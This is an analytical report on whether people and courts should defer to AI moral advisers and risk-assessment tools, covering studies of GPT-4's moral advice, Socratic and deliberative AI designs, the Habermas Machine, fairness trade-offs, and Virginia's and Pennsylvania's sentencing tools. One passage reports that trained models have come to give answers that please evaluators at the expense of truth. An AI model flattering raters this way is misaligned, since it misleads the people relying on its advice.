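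The philosopher Sarah McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference but thinks moral experts are hard to identify. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert in *Are there moral experts?*, she compares moral experts with weather apps. If an app predicts rain in the next half hour, anyone can check by going outside. But there is no comparable check when the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree. People have to use their own moral judgment to choose between them, which is what they wanted help with. Pierson and Gibert point out that someone with poor judgment will tend to pick advisers who share her errors.

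Someone who chose whichever adviser agreed with her most often would choose a chatbot that repeated her own opinions over a perfect adviser. In the earlier example, the person is right 75% of the time and the adviser 90%, and they agree in 70% of cases. She would agree with a perfect adviser in 75% of cases and with the chatbot in all of them.

Howell thinks that critics exaggerate the difficulty of knowing whether an adviser is reliable. People can test it on questions they judge well and then trust it on others, or they can rely on what other people say about it, as they do with scientists. They also don't usually demand proof of reliability before believing someone, such as a stranger giving directions. But success on questions about promises and white lies may not carry over to decisions about bail. Relying on other people's opinions also works better for scientists than for moral advisers,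 because someone has been able to check the scientists' predictions.

McGrath suggests that a record of past disagreements can also be evidence of who judges better. If someone has often disagreed with another person and, on reflection, usually come round to that person's view, she has reason to think that person is more likely to be right next time. Similarly, Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and McGrath concedes that such a record would count in favour of their utilitarianism. But coming round to a chatbot's view is weaker evidence if the chatbot did the persuading, because a sufficiently eloquent chatbot could build a good record even if its judgment were poor.

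Qualifications do little to show who has better moral judgment. Singer's criteria for moral expertise are logical skill, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and time to reflect. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate could meet these criteria, and that professors who easily meet them still disagree. A language model's command of ethical theory is therefore not enough to show that its verdicts are reliable.

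This problem is more serious when mistakes harm other people. Enoch's duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing also applies to choosing an adviser, and a court that defers to a bad one may do more wrong than a court that never defers.

### What ratings of moral advice measure

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a separate study, people rated GPT's moral explanations slightly above those of other people. Scientific American quotes the conclusion that language models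 "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

The raters were ordinary people recruited online, and they may have missed flaws that a specialist would see. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. The study used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the release of GPT-4, the model it tested, so that GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. Participants did not know who had written the advice. They found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

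So the favourable ratings don't come only from people who know little about ethics. But high ratings can have causes other than sound moral judgment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones, which undergraduates had written. A reply to that study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

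Training may also inflate the ratings, because developers adjust language models toward the answers people prefer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that models have consequently begun to produce answers that appeal to evaluators at the expense of the truth. A high rating then partly reflects how well the training worked.

Even experts reading advice in a neutral style can only compare it with their own moral views. In 1800, a panel of respected clergymen might have given high marks to advice that defended slavery. The ratings do show that many people, including some specialists, find the models' arguments useful, which is a good reason to read them. But someone who reads and assesses the arguments is taking advice rather than deferring, and doesn't need proof that the model is an expert.

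### If everyone follows the same adviser

Suppose that 1,000 judges face the same moral question, such as whether youth should count in a defendant's favour. If each decides independently and is right 75% of the time, about 250 of them will get it wrong. If they all follow the adviser, which is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong, and otherwise none do. The expected number of mistakes falls from 250 to 100, so the case for deference still holds for each judge, although the mistakes now happen together.

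Groups can use disagreement to find the truth. If seven people who are each right 75% of the time decide independently and then vote, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. (This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.) If all seven instead defer to an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more reliable, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90%.

Real people's errors are never fully independent. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and McGrath observes that reformers struggle partly because people see so many otherwise good people taking part in a practice and infer that it can't be wrong. Seven judges from the same town and law school would therefore gain less from a vote than the calculation suggests, and an adviser without their shared prejudices might correct them all. But an adviser that learned its morality from existing texts may repeat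 the common prejudices of its time. If everyone in Bentham's day had deferred to such an adviser, nobody would have made the case for animals.

The adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu describe would reduce this danger, because users with different values would get different advice. Those users would still share its factual errors and moral filters. Consulting several chatbots might also help, but less if they were trained on much the same text.

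A shared mistake is also harder on the people it affects. When judges err independently, a defendant who loses in one court may win on appeal. But if the adviser gives too little weight to youth, the mistake affects every nineteen-year-old defendant, and an appeal is less likely to correct it because the appeal judge consults the same adviser. Courts could keep some of the benefit of independent judgment by having judges record a provisional decision before they see the advice. Judges could still defer to the adviser, and researchers and appeal courts would have a record of where the two disagree.

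## The case for advice that questions and argues, and how it has fared in tests

Some people argue that AI should supply questions, counterarguments and missing facts, and let people reach the conclusion themselves. Much of the appeal is that users then have no verdict to defer to. Proponents share Vallor's worry that people will lose practice in moral judgment, but they think a well-designed AI could give people more practice than they get now.

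Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare an adviser that questions and argues to a man who points at the window so his friend can see that it is raining without taking his word for it. People need some reason to take a question seriously, though. A biologist laughs when a colleague who always jokes about her statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, but she rechecks her data when a trained statistician asks the same question.

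### One dilemma and three designs

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes an imaginary group of English hospitals in a pandemic, with 32 ventilators for 58 eligible patients. The hospitals must adopt one of four rules:

1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook worsens.
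2. Rank patients by prognosis, and settle a tie for the last ventilator with a lottery that favours health service staff and people from deprived areas.
3. Allocate once, by prognosis, and never take a ventilator away for another patient's sake.
4. Follow the first rule, but add points for essential workers.

A bare recommendation would name one of these rules for a doctor on the hospitals' committee to accept or reject. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, instead propose software that would start from the doctor's answer. Suppose she favours the first rule because it saves the most lives. The assistant would test the facts behind her answer, for example by asking whether the survival scores are as accurate for disabled patients as for others. It would ask what she means by "survive", since leaving intensive care and living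 another five years are different outcomes. It would also look for gaps in her logic. If saving the most lives justifies moving a ventilator, it may also justify extra points for nurses, who will go on to save other patients, and she may not accept that.

The assistant would also tell her how ethicists have argued about withdrawing treatment, and point out where her view departs from the law or common opinion. If sensors showed that she had hardly slept, it would warn her that this was a bad time to decide. Once she had decided, it would advise her on how to carry out her decision. She might keep the rule she started with, but she should be able to defend it in her own words and apply her reasons to a new case, as Hills requires for understanding.

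Lara and Deckers prefer this to the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu describe, which works out what the user's own values imply. The user doesn't need to see how her values lead to its advice, so if it broke down she might decide no better than before she had it. It also gives her little reason to question those values. In a later article, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara argues that technology can't improve people morally unless it takes their autonomy seriously.

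But the Socratic assistant isn't as neutral as Lara and Deckers intend. If a user appeals to the general happiness in one judgment and to respect for persons in another, it would press her for a single criterion that makes her judgments coherent. Ross would have to refuse to give one, because he saw no general rule for ranking duties. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) make the opposite objection in *AI Moral Enhancement*, that the assistant is too neutral to teach anyone much. They argue that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian".

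Volkman and Gabriels therefore want several AI advisers, each trained in one tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who would argue with the user and with each other. In the ventilator case, a utilitarian adviser might defend moving the ventilator, a Kantian one might argue against it, and the doctor would question both. Volkman and Gabriels admit that this would make moral thinking harder, and they consider that a philosopher's proper job. They would judge the result by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the doctor says afterwards, as a teacher judges a philosophy student. Experiments on such systems have mostly measured outcomes other than these qualities.

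Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would let the hospitals use AI to find options and considerations but not to justify a choice. The distinction comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who separated the way scientists arrive at a hypothesis from the way they justify it. Rivelli's procedure has four stages:

1. Researchers map the existing literature on the problem with text-analysis software.
2. Experts state a guiding principle, such as precaution, and use a language model to turn it into several competing rules, each written as explicit steps.
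3. A committee of different people meets without the AI. It chooses, amends or rejects the rules, and records its reasons and any dissent.
4. The hospitals monitor the results and must revise or revoke the rule if these differ from what the committee expected.

One could object that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Rivelli answers that a model "can display an argument, while only a human can assert it", because asserting an argument means taking responsibility for it. The committee could therefore adopt a model's argument word for word, as long as its members understood it and took responsibility for it.

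Rivelli is more concerned that the committee would simply approve whatever the model had drafted. His safeguards are competing options for the committee to compare, explicit steps that make flaws easier to find, and a duty to write down reasons. Changing the committee's task in these ways looks more promising than just telling people to verify, which failed in Skitka's experiment. But a committee can choose carefully among four rules without thinking of a fifth that the model left out, and its members can write their reasons after making up their minds.

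### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

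In the plain versions, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing versions, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI, plain versions | AI, forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled success on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on them. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. Going by the figures, people in the forcing versions did slightly worse where the AI was right, with about 67% correct against 72%, although a gap this small could be due to chance. The three forcing versions did about equally well, so the experiment supports making people decide first no more than it supports the other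 two.

Buçinca and colleagues measured accuracy, and every meal had a correct answer. Like the cockpit experiments, theirs can't show how carefully people weigh values.

Later work is less encouraging. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, describe the record of explanations and cognitive forcing as "mixed at best", and warn that forcing can lead people to reject good advice. In their experiment, one group made a prediction, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then made a final choice. When the AI was wrong, this group's final choices were still wrong 65% of the time.

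### Arguing with the machine

Ma and colleagues tested whether discussion would help more. They asked 153 people who had been to graduate school in the United States to predict whether applicants would receive an offer. Of these, 54 worked alone, 51 saw the AI's answer and explanation after making their own prediction, and 48 used a system called Deliberative AI.

Users of Deliberative AI first stated how much each part of an application, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's figures beside their own and could argue about the differences in a chat. The AI revised its opinion by this formula:

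new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the system's rating of the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 20 points to her chances, while the user estimates 10. If U and S are both 0.5, the AI changes its estimate to 15. The AI can therefore only keep its estimate or move it towards the user's. People who argue sometimes reach a position that neither held at first, which the formula rules out. One participant wondered whether the AI had really changed its opinion or was just programmed to respond that way.

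The discussion made users less likely to defer to the AI when it was wrong. Users of Deliberative AI were right 59.8% of the time, against 52.4% for those who saw only an explanation, and their error rate when the AI was wrong fell from 65% to 47%. They did not reject significantly more of its correct answers, but they were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. Ma and colleagues chose cases so hard that the AI was right only half the time, and they caution that the benefit may not carry over to a more accurate system.

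Some users came closer to moral reasoning in the chats. The AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones because of a bias in its training data, and 15 of the 48 users noticed. One asked why an applicant's country should matter. However, the study scored users on how accurately they predicted admissions offices' decisions, and those offices might share the bias. If they did, a user who refused on principle to consider nationality could have made less accurate predictions despite reasoning well.

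### A panel of simulated ethicists

Zohny's system, ADEPT, has a language model play every member of an ethics committee. In the test on the ventilator case, each of two panels had six simulated members, who gave opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret. Both panels included a consequentialist, an intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. The other two members were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist on the first panel, and a Kantian and a legal adviser on the second.

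Both panels chose the second rule, the lottery for ties, by four votes to two, but their arguments differed. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, the first panel worried about bias in the survival scores and about whether removing a ventilator amounts to intentional killing. On the second panel, the legal adviser argued that both rules allowing removal might break the law. Between the two panels, the nurse and the consequentialist switched from the first rule to the lottery, and the virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to the third rule. Zohny writes that all four members who sat on both panels changed their final positions, but the published votes show only three changes.

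Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can change its reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence for this because each panel debated only once. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so running the first panel again might also have moved some votes. Repeating each debate many times would show how much of the change came from the new members.

ADEPT could still help a real committee find arguments it had missed. Its simulated members sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so someone would have to check the facts. Zohny recorded votes and analysed the arguments, but no human took part, so the test can't show whether reading such a debate makes anyone reason better. The panel also fell short of what Volkman and Gabriels have in mind, because one model spoke for every member and none was separately trained in a tradition.

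### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with groups of real people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and reviews experiments published in 2024 by a team that included several of the same researchers. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes to choose a winner. The members see the winning statement, write criticisms of it, and vote on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

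Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more weight.

These tests measured endorsement and agreement. Tessler and colleagues hope such systems will ease a conflict that political scientist James Fishkin described between including many people, treating them equally and having them think carefully. The results are mainly evidence about the first two aims. People may have moved closer together because they heard a good argument or because they liked a tactful sentence. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, the machine doesn't inform participants and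 only looks for common ground among people who already know the facts.

A drafted consensus can also replace the argument it summarises, because participants send their opinions to the machine rather than answering one another. Everyone on the ventilator committee might endorse a statement that doctors should save as many lives as possible while treating each patient fairly, but that would leave open the question they disagreed about, which is whether doctors may take a ventilator away. In 2025 the critic Volpe argued that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas himself understood it. The criticism stage only partly addresses this problem. It lets dissenters object, and the extra weight given to minorities suggests that their objections influenced the machine's output, but they were still responding to a draft rather than to a person who could reply.

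*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people. Participants in a mediated debate have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits the debate even when the mediator is fast. Using AI representatives would let many more people be represented, but it gives up what Lara and Deckers wanted from a machine, because the person no longer does the reasoning.

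### Effort and steering

People have good reasons to avoid advice that takes more effort to use. Users of Deliberative AI spent a median of 236 seconds on each decision, compared with 33 seconds for people who saw only an explanation. At that rate, a judge with 40 bail hearings a day would need more than two extra hours. Users of Deliberative AI were also less satisfied than people who worked alone, and trusted the AI less than the explanation group did. The lower trust was reasonable because the AI was wrong half the time, but a company selling such a system might still see it as a problem.

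When the advice was bad, people in the meal experiment tended to do better with the versions they liked and trusted less. The dislike was mild, and average ratings of the forcing and plain versions did not differ significantly. A more serious problem is that forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among those who don't, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. An adviser that only asks questions may be least helpful to the people most inclined to defer. Many of them could also ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

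Questions can steer people too. Landes and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks a diner, "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The wording implies that the diner should choose the pizza. Steering can be harder to spot when each question is fair on its own. An assistant that asked the doctor only about patients who lose a ventilator, and never about those who die waiting for one, would push her towards the third rule without saying anything false.

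Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to be more persuasive than any human adviser, partly because people trust machines that have performed well and partly because users would feel that the decision was their own. They count this as an advantage, but it would also make a biased assistant more dangerous, because users would defend its conclusions as their own. Some experiments suggest that an adviser's reasons add no persuasive force to its verdict. If so, the danger is greater, because users could feel persuaded by an argument that had little effect on them.

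Advisers with openly different outlooks would make steering easier to notice, unless they all shared one model's blind spots. The hospitals could also publish the assistant's questions, so that patients' groups could point out any that were missing.

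## The case for settling trade-offs in public before the system is used

A judge with 40 bail hearings in a day has no time to debate whether a new offence is five times as bad as a detention. A legislature has time for that debate and can hear from victims and defendants first. Some people therefore want the moral debate to happen while officials are still deciding what a tool will predict, where to set its threshold and which mistakes to tolerate. A judge who followed the tool would then be applying a public decision rather than unknowingly adopting a stranger's values.

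### Choices that a tool's makers can't avoid

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms expose choices that human discretion hides. Its main subject is discrimination law. A woman who doesn't get a job may never learn why, because the employer may lie or may not know his own reasons.

An algorithm that ranks candidates for a job, a college place or release from jail needs more explicit instructions than a person does. Its makers must choose an outcome to predict, the information it may use and the past cases it will learn from. If they keep records, outsiders can examine each choice. Outsiders can also change one fact about a candidate, such as her sex, and run the program again, but nobody can rerun an employer's decision this way.

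These choices often involve moral questions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a city where black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and the police catch every offender, but half the arrests of black residents are false. An algorithm that isn't given data on race has to treat all arrests alike, so it will overstate the risk that black defendants will miss court. One that is given this data will learn to give black defendants' arrests less weight. The makers have to decide whether the algorithm may treat two people with the same record differently because of their race.

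An algorithm can also show the trade-offs of each option. An earlier study by Kleinberg and others simulated bail decisions in New York and found that an algorithm could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the study also suggested that the city could instead cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. The simulation can't show whether one of these outcomes or a mixture of the two would be best.

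But a company that has to choose an outcome doesn't have to defend its choice in public. It can pick one because the data are cheap and never mention it. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this, and say the benefits depend on laws requiring the makers to store their data and designs and open them to inspection. Without such laws, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The argument also fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot has no single outcome or threshold for a legislature to set.

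### Two kinds of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its tool was fair. Two reasonable tests of fairness can give opposite results for the same tool, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people shows.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
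| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool flags 60% of reoffenders in each group, and a flagged person in either group has a 60% chance of reoffending. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

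The gap follows from the different rates of reoffending. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

t × [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v].

With t and v both at 60%, this comes to 0.4 × r / (1 − r), which is 40% when half the group reoffends and 10% when a fifth does. If t and v are the same for both groups, the error rates can match only if r is also the same or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

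A court could insist on equal error rates instead. If the tool wrongly flagged 40% of non-reoffenders in the second group too, it would flag 320 of them along with the 120 reoffenders, and only 27% of flagged people in that group would reoffend. A judge who treated every flag alike would then detain people in the second group on much weaker evidence. If the tool wrongly flagged only 10% of non-reoffenders in the first group and still caught 300 reoffenders, 86% of flagged people there would reoffend, so a flag would again be stronger evidence in the first group than in the second.

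*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if people who receive it reoffend at the rate it indicates, whichever group they belong to. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't both be calibrated and balance its errors between them.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool that gives both a score and a recommendation can have calibrated scores and equal error rates in its recommendations, and the method works on COMPAS data. This is only a partial solution, because the formula still applies to the recommendations. If their error rates are equal, a recommendation to detain must indicate a higher chance of reoffending in one group than in the other. Somebody still has to choose between recommendations that indicate the same risk in both groups and equal error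 rates, and collecting more data won't settle that choice.

### How Virginia chose its cutoff

When Virginia's legislature asked for a risk assessment tool, it specified a share of offenders rather than a level of risk. In the 1990s the state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that legislators, worried about overcrowding, adopted the tool as a "release valve". The legislature asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool that could identify the 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could consider alternatives such as probation.

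The commission did as they asked. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Integration of Offender Recidivism Risk Assessment into Virginia Sentencing* (2008) explains that in 2001 it chose a cutoff of 35 points because a quarter of prison-bound offenders scored that or less. About 12% of those offenders reoffended, compared with 38% of those who scored more.

The legislature had decided how many people to spare from prison, but the points for each factor, including youth, came from statistics about who had reoffended. An unemployed nineteen-year-old man with no record who committed a felony theft scored 41: 11 for theft, 8 for being male, 13 for being under 30 and 9 for not having regular work. A married man of 50 with the same offence, record and lack of work scored 28, because he did not get the 13 points for being under 30. The tool recommended an alternative to prison only for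 the older man.

In 2001, the American Civil Liberties Union urged legislators to block the tool. It argued that the tool punished people for who they were rather than for what they had done, and that a person can differ greatly from their group's average. The legislature still approved statewide use starting in July 2002.

In 2003 legislators reopened the question and told the commission to look for more low-risk offenders. The commission found that with a cutoff of 38, the tool would recommend alternatives for about 511 more people a year, and the reconviction rate among everyone recommended for them would rise only from 12.4% to 13.6%. The commission concluded that the change would pose no significant risk to public safety, and the legislature agreed.

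Those rates are averages that include everyone below the old cutoff. The commission also published the share of offenders at each score, which gives an estimated rate of about 18% for the newly added people alone. The rate was about 31% for people who scored 39, whom the new cutoff still excluded. By the formula used earlier for bail, stopping at 38 roughly implies that a new felony is between three and six times as bad as a prison sentence. The commission did not mention any such ratio in its account of the change. An outsider can work out the ratio from the published figures and object to it, which supports Kleinberg and colleagues. But the case also shows that officials can set a threshold without discussing the values behind it.

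The people who set the cutoff were mostly officials or their appointees. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2004 Annual Report* (2004), the chief justice appointed the chair and six judges, the legislature appointed five members and the governor four, and the attorney general also had a seat. At least one of the governor's appointees had to be a crime victim or represent a victims' organisation, but no seat was reserved for someone who had been to prison. The commission published its minutes, though, and elected legislators approved its main decisions, so the process was more public than a judge's private reasoning.

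### Pennsylvania's hearings

Pennsylvania consulted far more widely. A 2010 law ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool, and the commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and held rounds of public hearings. The radio station WESA reported "wall-to-wall opposition" at one hearing in Philadelphia in December 2018. The AI Now Institute (2019) objected that risk scores perpetuate racial bias and improperly shape how judges see individual cases, a concern close to that of van Domselaar and Banks.

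The opposition led the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to revise the tool. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) describes the changes, which followed the 2018 hearings and a review by students at Carnegie Mellon University. The commission dropped a separate scale for crimes against people because under 5% of offenders went on to commit one and too many of the scale's warnings were false. It also raised the cutoff for "high risk" from 10 points to 12, which reduced the high-risk group from about 16% of offenders to just under 5%.

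The commission also decided to stop showing judges the score. Judges would see only a note recommending a fuller report on the offender, as the state bar association had suggested. The same note would appear whether the score was unusually high or unusually low. The tool would prompt judges to find out more rather than give them a label, much as advocates of advice in the form of questions would want. But because nobody in the courtroom could see the score, a defendant couldn't easily dispute it.

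Constitutional concerns about gender also came up at the hearings, since the tool gave men one extra point. In the commission's data, 35% of men and 26% of women had reoffended. Removing the point would have raised the share of women rated high risk from 7.9% to 14.0% and left men's ratings unchanged. The commission kept the point because it decided that accurate ratings for women mattered more than giving both sexes the same points.

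The students and the commission also disagreed about how accurate the tool was. The students stressed that 48% of the people it rated high risk did not reoffend. The commission answered that the tool had correctly rated 77% of those who did reoffend. Both figures come from the same 45,852 cases, and which matters more depends on how bad one thinks it is to mislabel someone.

The commission had wanted to avoid that question. It set its cutoffs at one standard deviation above and below the average score, partly so that it wouldn't have to choose them by comparing kinds of error, which it called a "political/unsystematic process of picking and choosing cut points." But using a standard deviation doesn't remove the value judgment. It puts about one offender in six in the high-risk group however harmful the likely crimes are, so it settles how many false alarms to accept without anyone having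 to justify the number. The commission moved the cutoff to 12 only after the students had challenged it.

The hearings could change how the tool worked, but the 2010 law already required one. Many opponents wanted no tool at all, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that some lawmakers wanted to scrap it. The commission adopted it in September 2019. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, this followed more than three years of hearings in which thousands of people spoke out against such tools.

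### Secret designs and outdated decisions

Citizens can't debate a design they aren't allowed to see. Virginia and Pennsylvania developed their own tools and published the points they assign, but many agencies lack the staff to do this and buy tools from companies that want to protect their product. Even Pennsylvania's process wasn't fully open, because the fuller reports were to draw on county probation offices' own assessments, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described Philadelphia's as a "black box" whose weighting of different factors was unclear.

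A government can make disclosure a condition of buying a tool. If the company refuses, the public can still debate part of the design, because a table of errors like the one above requires only a list of who was flagged and who reoffended. But the table won't show whether the tool counts unemployment or youth against people, and some citizens will object to those factors whatever the error rates are.

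Public decisions can also go out of date. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for the results of a tool that still relies on old data after conditions have changed. Agencies often can't afford updates, especially when only the original seller can provide them. Virginia, by contrast, changed its cutoff in 2004 and, after a new study between 2010 and 2012, replaced the tool with two, one for drug offenders and one for theft and fraud. Pennsylvania's tool took effect in July 2020, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists no research on it from after 2019. A law that made every threshold expire after a few years would force officials to defend each one again.

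A public debate can also reach a bad answer. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to sentence more harshly as elections approach, to satisfy voters who tend to favour harsher sentences. Those voters might choose a harsher threshold than most judges would. But they already influence sentences through elections, and a published threshold would at least give defendants' advocates something specific to argue against.

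### Cases nobody foresaw

No legislature will write a rule for a robber who goes back to return his victim's phone. Stevenson and Doleac see good reason to let judges override "one-size-fits-all risk scores", but they add that when judges can do this, voters can't assume a reform will achieve its stated goal. In fiscal 2025, judges gave an alternative to only 49.3% of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report*.

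Some overrides happen because the public decision left out a consideration, not because the case is unusual. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants with high scores. The legislature had asked for a tool that would save prison space without endangering the public, and had not asked for one that considered what offenders deserve. If most judges think that youth reduces blame, the legislature could debate a separate cutoff for young offenders instead of letting each sentence depend on which judge the defendant gets.

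Kleinberg and colleagues point out that records can show exactly where people override an algorithm. If judges also had to give their reasons, a commission could look for patterns and bring them to the next public review. Judges would still need to be able to recognise a case that the rule doesn't fit, and Vallor's argument suggests that they may lose this skill if they only ever apply thresholds set by others.

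## Do judges keep weighing competing aims when they see a risk score?

Virginia's judges could ignore the state's risk tool, so their sentences show how they responded to an optional recommendation. The tool recommended an alternative to prison for offenders who scored up to 38 points. A one-point difference is almost no evidence of how dangerous an offender is, and no evidence of what he deserves. So if offenders with 38 points go to prison noticeably less often than those with 39, the recommendation is the likely reason.

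Stevenson and Doleac used a regression discontinuity design to compare offenders just either side of the cutoff. In the 2019 version of their study, those on the lenient side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. If judges had weighed safety, liberty and desert from scratch in every case, there would have been no such jump at the cutoff, so they must have let the recommendation replace some of that weighing. But they often did not follow it. As in fiscal 2025, they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one.

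### Sparing the young

Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the tool arrived, using offenders it didn't cover to account for other changes. People with high scores began to get longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, while the overall rate of incarceration stayed the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, even though locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced crime.

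Part of the explanation is that judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the tool recommended. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Their sentences grew by 12% relative to older defendants', compared with 53% under full compliance.

These judges decided many cases like the nineteen-year-old's, and most of the time they seem to have taken into account that young people are usually less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. The leniency is the best field evidence that judges keep weighing desert after seeing a score that leaves it out, because the overrides follow a pattern that a judge could defend and apply to the next case. Still, young defendants fared worse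 than they had before the tool was introduced. Judges who went easy on teenagers out of habit, without giving much thought to each one, would also have produced the same figures.

The version that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 reaches the same main conclusions. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other aims, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the simulations, strict compliance would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened young offenders' sentences. Judges could have avoided this tradeoff by sparing young offenders the longer sentences while accepting more of the recommendations for older, low-risk offenders.

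Other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that race also predicted when Virginia's judges would depart from the tool, and that these departures led to longer sentences for black offenders. In the 2019 version, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. The tool did not widen racial gaps statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts where it had the most influence.

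Yi-Jen Ho led a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, recommending an alternative to incarceration made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid it for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Judges disproportionately rejected these recommendations when the offender was black. The reduction in jail for low-risk offenders is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, who found a similar reduction, offset by more jail for high-risk offenders.

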